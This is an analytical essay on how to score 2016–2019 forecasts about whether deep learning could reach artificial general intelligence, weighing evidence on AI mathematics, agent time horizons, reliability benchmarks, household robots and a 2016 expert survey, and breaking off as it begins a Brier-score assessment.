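# Scoring the 2016–2019 predictions about deep learning and artificial general intelligence

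## Deep learning and the question of general intelligence in 2016–2019

In deep learning, engineers build a neural network with many layers and train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on data or increase the reward it collects. By 2016, most of the well-known advances in artificial intelligence relied on this method. Over the next four years, researchers disagreed about whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some expected it to get there without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, while others expected it to stop well short. Many of them published their predictions before present-day language models existed, so those predictions can now be checked against later developments.

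### The terms of the dispute

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, each unit holding a number. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains how a network is trained, using the example of a program that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. If the photograph measures 100 by 100 pixels, the bottom layer has 10,000 units, one for the brightness of each pixel, and the top layer has two, for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". Every connection between units has a weight, which sets how much of one unit's number passes to the next. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The training procedure, called backpropagation, takes a labelled picture, measures how wrong the top units are, works back down through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction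 that best reduces it. After millions of pictures, the network is good at recognizing hot dogs, even though nobody has given it a description of one.

Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with many layers. Hinton and two students did not use it to beat the best image-recognition systems until 2012, when computers were far faster. Perhaps the idea had lacked only hardware during those years, in which case more hardware would bring more progress. MIT Technology Review leaned toward the opposite view, that the field relied on a single technique three decades old and might already have got most of the possible gains from it.

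Reinforcement learning uses the same sort of network without labelled answers. The program acts, receives a reward (for winning a game, say), and adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This takes many attempts. VentureBeat's *Understanding the limits of deep learning* gives the example of a program that would have to die thousands of times to learn to avoid cars in the street.

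In symbolic AI, the older tradition, programmers write down explicit facts and rules, and the program reasons over them by logic or by searching through possibilities one at a time. A hybrid system combines a neural network with explicit machinery, such as a search procedure or a proof checker. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further on feedback and on tasks. In 2016 the most famous AI system in the world played a board game, and nobody was making forecasts about LLMs under that name.

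### What forecasters could see

That system was AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described a program with two kinds of network, one to propose moves and one to estimate who was winning. The researchers trained them on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. A search procedure used both kinds of network to look ahead. The program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0, a feat the researchers said had been thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. After the match, DeepMind wrote in a post for Google that it was still a long way from a machine able to "flexibly perform the full range of intellectual tasks a human can", which it took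 as the mark of AGI.

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the network began with random play. Combining it with search produced better moves than the network could find alone. The network then trained on the results, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

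People's interpretations of AlphaGo Zero depended a good deal on what they already believed. David Silver, who led the work, told the news agency AFP that "algorithms matter much more" than data or computing power, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported at the time. The program also ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while its predecessor had needed 48. But *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by the rival laboratory OpenAI, estimated that the computation used to train well-known systems had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012, some 300,000-fold in all, with AlphaGo Zero using the most. A believer in hybrid systems could fairly reply to both that the network had never played at this level without an explicit search procedure.

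The most important development for language attracted less notice. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design built on "attention", which lets the network draw directly on the other words in a passage when it processes each word, instead of working through them in order. The paper presented the transformer mainly as an improvement in translation. On a standard English-to-German test it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above the previous best, and it took much less time to train. It also did well on grammatical parsing. OpenAI's analysis of the computation used in AI research put the paper in an appendix of results that had needed only modest amounts. It listed the transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million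 billion operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero had used about 20,000 times as much, and forecasters looking for progress towards AGI in 2017 had good reason to focus on Go.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first strong hint that the transformer could do more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls it a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model, with over ten times the parameters (adjustable weights) and data. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Yet it could crudely answer questions, summarise and translate without training for those tasks. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7% against a previous record of 63.7%; people score above 92%. On most practical tasks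 it remained far behind specialised systems. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI hypothesised that more computation and data would improve its performance.

Few people could test that guess for themselves. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version of the model, citing the risk of misuse, and shared the full model with selected partners in May 2019. It released the full model to the public on 5 November 2019, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported.

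In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained by much the same method as GPT-2. The largest 2019 transformer language model they list had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many. At this size, GPT-3 could often perform a new task from a written instruction and perhaps a few dozen worked examples, with no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which matched the best systems working under the same conditions. GPT-2 had answered 4% correctly on a comparable set of questions. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, describes the new behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

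Nobody who made a forecast between 2016 and 2019 had seen a model on the scale of GPT-3, and its results surprised even supporters of larger networks. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay in favour of such networks, admits to having suspected before GPT-3 that returns were already diminishing, and knows of no one who predicted in numbers what would happen at which scale. For the scoring, this means that forecasters who bet on size were extrapolating far beyond their data, and that those who doubted them were not overlooking an existing result.

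### Four positions

The boldest view was that scaled-up networks would be enough to reach AGI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that use growing computation always overtake methods that build in human knowledge. He did not claim in the essay that existing networks would become AGI. Branwen attributes that claim to a few researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

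A larger and more respectable group took deep learning as the base but thought that AGI would need major new ideas. Hinton himself said in September 2017 that his view of backpropagation was "throw it all away and start again". Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reported him as saying that real progress would probably take entirely new methods. Branwen interpreted DeepMind's plan as finding the right algorithms for one brain function after another and then scaling each up.

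Other researchers, many with a background in cognitive science or older branches of AI, held that deep learning had to be combined with symbolic methods or replaced. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 leading figures, Ford (2018) sums up the attitude of the agnostics and critics as "one tool in the toolbox". The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of this group, wrote in *Deep Learning* in January 2018 that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" on the way to AGI.

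Some thought that nobody could tell. Ford says this about all the questions listed in the book, while insisting that the experts' opinions deserve weight. OpenAI thought it a mistake to be confident that the growth in computation would stop soon, but added that past trends could not show how long it would last or what it would lead to.

These camps overlap more than the outline suggests. François Chollet, a leading deep learning engineer, wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017) that scaling would relieve the method's weaknesses only superficially. He proposed that machines learn and reuse computer programs, which puts him close to the advocates of hybrids. Search is even harder to assign to one camp. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale without apparent limit, so he counts the search inside AlphaGo as a success for computation, while someone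 from the symbolic tradition would claim the same search as evidence that neural networks need help.

### Why it mattered for AI safety

The disagreement had practical consequences for people working on AI safety, a small part of the field, because they had to decide what to work on. Their central problem, alignment, is how to make a very capable system pursue what people want.

If AGI were to come from systems like those of the day, researchers could test a method of control on an existing network, fix its failures, and expect some of what they learned to hold as networks grew. Competition was another reason to develop safety methods that worked with the leading technique, because if the safe version of a system were much less efficient than the unsafe one, somebody would build the unsafe one. Paul Christiano argued for planning around "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI whose construction reveals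 nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. If AGI instead depended on an idea nobody had yet had, detailed knowledge of 2017's networks might be worthless by the time it arrived, and theory that holds for any reasoning agent, whatever its architecture, looked more useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on such theory.

Forecasts shaped research plans less than this suggests, though, so a safety researcher's choice of work is weak evidence of what that researcher predicted. A theorist could accept that deep learning would reach AGI and still want the theory, because people who train a network to reason do not learn why it reasons as it does, and so have little reason to trust it on questions where they cannot check the answer. An experimenter could doubt that networks would be enough and still start with them, because the attempt would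 either produce a method of control or reveal a definite obstacle, which would be worth knowing.

### Sufficiency, timing and danger

People often conflated three questions: whether deep learning is enough to produce AGI, when AGI will arrive, and how dangerous it will be. Answering one does not settle either of the others.

The claim that deep learning is not enough for AGI does not imply that AGI is far away, because the missing idea may turn up soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a later essay, argues against that inference using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In the law's usual mathematical form, a method that has stood for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of going at least t more years without an equally important successor. The essay counts nine years since the transformer, which gives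 an even chance of something as important within nine more years and a one-in-four chance within three, since 9/(9 + 3) is 75%. For deep learning as a whole, at sixteen years, the chance reaches one in four after a little over five more years. The rule is crude and contains nothing specific to AI, but the objection to the inference does not depend on it. Nor does believing that deep learning is enough imply that AGI is near, since someone may think that large enough networks would do the job and also that the necessary computation is decades off.

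We can learn little about a forecaster's view of deep learning from a date alone. When Ford asked the interviewees for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, only two answered on the record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Their views on neural networks are in the rest of their interviews.

Danger is a separate question, and a system can be dangerous without being AGI. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared the model would be used to produce fake news and spam, even though the model sometimes wrote about fires happening under water. Two forecasters might also agree on the method and the date but disagree about whether people could control the result. The scores that follow cover only sufficiency and timing, not forecasters' views of the danger.

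## Choosing the predictions and deciding what would make them true

Anyone who scores a prediction from 2017 has to decide whether to count it and what would have made it true. Scorers now know what happened, so their rules have to be explicit enough for a reader to see when they favour one side. It helps to choose the statements first, then sort them into distinct claims, then write a resolution rule for each claim (which evidence would make it true, false or still open), and only then look at the evidence.

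### Admitting a statement

A statement qualifies if a scorer can show when and where its author made it, and in what words. The date has to fall between 2016 and 2019, because a forecast about large language models was much easier to make after GPT-3. The exact words matter because paraphrases tend to drop the hedges. Marcus wrote in January 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Dropping "may well" would turn what is closer to a warning into a forecast, though neither version gives a date for the wall. The source matters because many remarks from those years, such as Hinton's comment about throwing backpropagation away, reached the public through journalists, who chose which sentence to print.

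Among the statements that qualify, the best evidence is a bet or a numerical forecast. Its terms are fixed in advance, the forecaster loses something by being wrong, and a probability lets a scorer measure how wrong the forecaster was. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 20% probability to an event that happened would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for that forecast, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

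A publication comes next. It has a date and an author who took a public risk, though its wording is usually looser than a bet's. A private document released later, such as a 2017 memo by Dario Amodei, ranks below a publication even if its date and wording are certain, because its author risked little and someone chose to release it. Recollection comes last. People who know how things turned out tend to misremember what they expected (hindsight bias), and the argument over what the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought of neural networks depends partly on disputed memories. A recollection can help to interpret an admitted statement, but it is not scored separately.

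The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, offers a working model for scoring predictions. Each edition closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each as a hit, partial or miss, with a one-line justification. The wording never changes after publication. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials earn half a point. For the ten forecasts from 2025, which produced two hits and five partials, giving half credit raises the score from 20% to 45%. A scorer who allows any leniency should therefore publish the strict figure beside the lenient one.

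### How selection distorts the record

Most people who had opinions about deep learning in 2017 are not famous, and nobody has gone back to look up what they wrote. Some of those who are famous became so because of how things turned out. Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies largely because neural networks kept improving, and if they had stopped in 2018, few people would care what he had expected. A partial remedy is to start from a list made at the time, such as the 23 people Ford interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence*, and score everyone on it who said anything definite. Ford chose people the boom had already made prominent, but events after 2018 could not have influenced his choices.

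The problem is worse for private beliefs. If a share p of private forecasts proved right, and right and wrong forecasts became public with probabilities r and w, then the share of right forecasts among the public ones is pr / (pr + (1 − p)w). With invented numbers, if 30% of the forecasts were right, and half of the right ones and one in twenty of the wrong ones became public, the public record would be 81% correct even though 70% of all the forecasts were wrong. A disclosed memo is therefore decent evidence of what its author thought but very poor evidence of what insiders in general thought.

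Vague wording causes problems when someone has to judge whether a prediction came true. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) shows how quickly this can happen, even to a careful forecaster. In January 2026 its author gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch and within the year, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, and the author announced that the milestone had been reached. Several people objected that the agents could not have explained the work well enough to write the paper. The author conceded that the outcome was ambiguous, but still felt the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", because they had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when they wrote it. The temptation to reinterpret a prediction is stronger after seven or eight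 years than after seven months, and Rodney Brooks has also reinterpreted his own wording. A verdict "in spirit" should count only towards a lenient score, and a forecaster's later explanation of what they meant should count only as far as the original text supports it.

The same author admits picking tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Resolution rules have the same bias. A computer can check a proof but not whether somebody organised a wedding well, so rules that use only clear-cut tests will overstate what the systems can do.

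### Five claims in one slogan

"Deep learning will be enough" can mean at least five different things:

1. The ingredient claim: deep learning will be part of whatever AGI turns out to be.
2. The no-stall claim: progress from deep learning will not stall by a given date.
3. The scale claim: methods already known, with more computing power, data and parameters, will produce broad competence.
4. The sufficiency claim: AGI will need no fundamentally new idea about intelligence.
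5. The date claim: AGI will arrive by a given year.

The ingredient claim is true if the first AGI contains a trained many-layered network and cannot do its work without it. It is false if AGI arrives without one. Hardly anyone disputed this claim, so a forecaster deserves almost no credit for getting it right. Even Marcus wrote that deep learning was not likely to disappear, "nor should it". A common argument for the claim, which Astral Codex Ten gives, is that the brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent.

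For the no-stall claim, a stall means two consecutive years in which the best deep learning systems make no clear gain on most of the broad tests that still leave room for improvement. This excludes, for example, a test on which every system already scores 98%. The claim is true for a given date if no stall has occurred by then. A warning with no date gets a limit of five years. The number is arbitrary, but without a limit the warning could never fail. The State of AI Report scores its own predictions just as strictly. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, and it still counts as one, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

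Scorers also need to check which problems a warning about a stall covered. François Chollet's December 2017 remark about "diminishing returns", which Marcus quoted at the start of his paper, concerned problems that deep learning had already transformed, such as vision and speech, so a later major advance in mathematics does not refute it.

The scale claim is true if a single trained system does demanding work at a professional level in at least three unrelated fields, without retraining between tasks, and its builders achieved this by scaling up methods already published when the forecaster wrote. It is false if no system reaches that level, or if systems reach it only through later methods. This broad competence falls well short of AGI, since the system may still fail at much of what people do.

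The sufficiency claim cannot be settled until AGI exists. It will then count as true if engineers can explain the system's abilities as the result of adjusting a network's weights to reduce error or raise reward, whatever the architecture or reward. It will count as false if the system would lose its generality without some idea that does not fit this description. Until then, evidence can support or weaken the claim but not settle it. Evidence supports a claim when it would surprise someone who had bet against that claim.

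A date claim is true if AGI, as the forecaster defined it, exists by the end of the year named, and false otherwise. The definition can make a large difference. High-level machine intelligence, the term used in a 2016 survey of experts, meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If robots could not clean a kitchen, that would count against the arrival of high-level machine intelligence but not of AGI. A median forecast gives the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to exist, which is not a date claim. The arrival of AGI in 2035 would therefore refute neither Kurzweil's median of 2029 nor Brooks's of 2200.

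### What counts as deep learning

The scale claim and the sufficiency claim both depend on how one classifies inventions made after the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten lists the main advances that led to current LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and written chains of reasoning in 2024. The essay treats these as a family tree and looks for the most recent ancestor that AGI will share with today's chatbots. If AGI branches off after 2024, few people will call it a new paradigm. If it branches off between 2010 and 2017, deep learning will have been enough, but LLMs will not. The essay attributes roughly that view to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

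Reasonable rulings range from lenient to strict. Under the most lenient, any method that adjusts a network's weights to reduce error or raise reward is deep learning, however recent, and a program that the network calls is part of its surroundings. Under the strictest, a method counts as known only if it had been published when the forecaster wrote. A later method that the system needs counts as a fundamentally new idea, and a system that relies on explicit machinery while working out an answer counts as a hybrid.

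The transformer is the easiest case. Engineers train it by backpropagation, as they did its predecessors, so it counts as deep learning under the lenient ruling. Under the strict ruling, the answer depends on the date of the prediction, because a forecaster could count on the transformer in 2018 but not in 2016. Still, it would be odd to credit the sceptics of 2016 with foreseeing it, since those who wanted symbolic methods were not asking for a better way to relate the words of a passage to one another.

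In training on human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the training then makes highly rated answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning with people as the source of the reward. Marcus used the failures of DeepMind's Atari-playing program as evidence against deep learning, though he described the program as a combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning. The successes of such combinations must therefore count in deep learning's favour, even if reinforcement learning is not itself deep learning. Predicting the next word fits even his narrow definition of deep learning as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns" with many-layered networks, since he allowed that the categories could be words. On the strict ruling, human feedback for chatbots is a later method, but their competence does not obviously depend on it, because GPT-3 could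 already learn tasks from a few worked examples in 2020.

Much more depends on written reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and training rewards the chains of steps that end in a correct answer. Under the lenient ruling this is again only weights and a reward, but under the strict ruling it is a method that arrived in 2024 and that current systems can hardly do without. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models simple questions and varied the amount of reasoning they wrote. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% for consistent success at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. A smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 44.7% over all the questions at high effort and 8.0% when it wrote no reasoning. These drops probably overstate how much models need written reasoning,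 because a model that has learned to rely on it will do worse without it than one that never had it.

The written steps do not make the system a hybrid, although an advocate of symbolic AI could call them symbolic because they are explicit statements that follow one another. A hybrid needs machinery separate from the network, and here the same network writes every step and no other program applies any rules.

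Tool use is different because a model that runs a program to multiply two numbers does rely on separate machinery. Under the strict ruling, that makes it a hybrid, but under the lenient ruling, it is no more a hybrid than an accountant with a spreadsheet. Models can also be tested without tools. Kelly and colleagues allowed neither search nor running code, and the five best models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, although the questions were easy.

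Whether a proof checker shares the credit for a proof depends on when it was used. Lean, the language that many of these projects use, tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the company's model and says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. Because Lean checked those arguments only after they were finished, the network gets the credit even under the strict ruling. In the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the AI agents used Lean themselves, according to TechSpot, and OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Under the strict ruling, that was a hybrid system with human help.

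A strict scorer still cannot attribute all AI mathematics to hybrid systems. The unit distance problem concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the model that disproved a leading conjecture about this problem was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

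Symbolic machinery may also be used during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. An explicit checker may therefore have shaped a network's weights even when it did not help produce a particular answer. Both rulings treat such a checker as part of the training environment, like the rules of Go that decided who won AlphaGo Zero's practice games, though an advocate of hybrid systems could reasonably disagree.

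The choice of ruling changes the verdict on the scale claim, because the best systems of 2026 use written reasoning, a technique no forecaster could have looked up in 2016–2019. It would also change the verdict on the sufficiency claim if a descendant of today's reasoning models became AGI, so two honest scorers could disagree about the same machine. It does not affect the ingredient claim, since a hybrid also contains a network, or the no-stall and date claims.

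### The evidence as of December 2026

Mathematics has supplied the most striking results. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", which resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The result has been formally checked in Lean. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof settles the Kakeya conjecture (on how little room is needed to turn a needle) in every dimension. OpenAI's model produced it on 18 October, and a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of results about the difficulty of computing problems had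 rested. The company calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. These results show that AI can reach the top of one field and that its progress has not recently stalled, but they are little evidence of how broad its abilities are.

A 2026 announcement from Anthropic, a rival company, gives a better idea of breadth in a single system. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic credits its new model with otherwise infeasible software migrations, the design of three working electronic devices, the solution of two open problems in black hole physics, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. That is professional work in more than three fields. But companies pick such highlights from a larger number of attempts, so a success rate is more informative. The Remote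 Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 2.5% for the best agent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. This is a very fast rise, though the model still falls short on most of the projects.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A simple form of the curve is

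P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and h is therefore the agent's 50% time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

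A model with a horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses self-contained ones with clear success criteria. The human times are for skilled people new to the project, who are slower than employees who already know it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. At the horizon length, the chance of success is even on average but varies from task to task. An agent running GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

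Outsiders have tested how reliable these numbers are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Testing the no-stall claim requires only the doubling time. Estimating a date for AGI also requires the horizons, and the assumption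 that they carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do not. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam infers from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

AI models do less well at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planned Obsolescence found no sign by August 2026 that an AI had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and expected poor reliability and judgement to be the obstacle.

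*Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability. Kelly and colleagues assembled 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all. They began with questions that at least one current model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. The five models that scored 96% to 98% on a single try did this on an average of 85.8% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Having the models write out more reasoning barely reduced these errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses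 in vision, the field in which deep learning became well known in 2012.

The comparison with people is less one-sided than the exam's title suggests. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the leading models scored on the full set in a single try, but nobody tested whether the same person would be right four times in a row. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, though models almost always solved it. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

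The pattern of failures is ambiguous evidence about whether some idea is missing. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked an ability should have trouble with the whole group, so this looks like unreliable use of an ability that the model has. A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion. In 2018 Marcus argued that an Atari-playing network had never learned what a paddle was, because it failed when experimenters changed the paddle's height. The same argument could apply to a model that solves three versions of a puzzle and misses the fourth.

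Household robots matter to forecasts that included physical work. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) noted in August 2026 that companies had only just begun to take pre-orders for machines that do laundry and tidy a living room. The robot it covered cost $1,688, and its maker planned a second batch of 100. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) described humanoid cleaning at €26 an hour in September. A month later, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a company betting that humanoids can cope with the cluttered homes where earlier automation struggled. Analysts quoted in *General-purpose home robots face sensing test* (Liao, 2026) still considered the market to be at an early stage and thought its growth would depend on reliable work in homes that change constantly. A price shows that a service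 is on offer, but not that the robot does the work well or without human help. Success rates from ordinary homes would be much better evidence.

### The state of the five claims

On this evidence, AGI does not yet exist. A system that falls short on more than half of a set of freelance projects does not meet the definition, regardless of what it can prove. Every system described above is built on a neural network, but without AGI the ingredient claim only leans towards true. The sufficiency claim leans towards true on the lenient ruling, because a decade of rapid gains has come from adjusting weights to reduce error or raise reward. Closing the remaining gap could still require something else.

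The choice between the strict and lenient rulings should depend on each forecaster's wording. If someone wrote that larger versions of existing networks would be enough, the strict ruling fits better, because scaling means leaving the method largely unchanged. The lenient ruling fits better for a forecaster who wrote that AGI would need no fundamentally new idea about intelligence, since it is hard to see writing out one's steps as such an idea.

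| Claim | Lenient ruling | Strict ruling | What would settle or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will be an ingredient of AGI | Leaning true | Leaning true | The arrival of AGI, with or without a neural network in it |
| Progress will not stall by a given date | Settled: true for dates up to now | Settled: true for dates up to now | For later dates, two years without clear gains |
| Known methods plus scale will yield broad competence | Settled: true | Leaning false | Equal competence in a large network trained only by methods in print when the forecaster wrote |
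| AGI will need no fundamentally new idea | Leaning true | Leaning false | The arrival of AGI, and an account of what it cannot do without |
| AGI will come by a given year | Settled: false for 2025 and earlier; open for later years | Settled: false for 2025 and earlier; open for later years | The arrival of AGI, or the end of the year named |

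## Scoring the numerical forecasts of AI researchers

Few people who took sides over deep learning attached probabilities to their claims. The main exception is a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers forecast when machines would outdo people at everything and when they would manage 32 much narrower tasks. The forecasts about narrow tasks are more useful for scoring because the dates for many of them have passed.

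### What researchers expected in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported answers from 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 they contacted. All had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which reduced the risk that researchers with strong views on AGI would be overrepresented.

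The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether it would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline year also depends on the analyst, since the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls.

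A smaller group answered a question about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gave it a 50% chance within 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for HLMI. These forecasts are very hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job that consists of those tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

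The unprocessed answers, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sets out in full, have the same problem. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. Respondents also put the automation of AI research at 50 years, ten years later than HLMI, although HLMI means that machines are better at every task, including AI research.

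The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. People asked about full automation had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The two answers are about 75 years apart, so "the date AI researchers expected" depends on which one is quoted.

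### Levermore's score for the first five and a half years

The 32 narrow tasks ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The formula for their Brier score is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tasks, pᵢ the forecast for task i, and oᵢ its outcome (1 or 0).

In March 2023, Levermore scored the survey's median answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The survey had called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year, and compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half.

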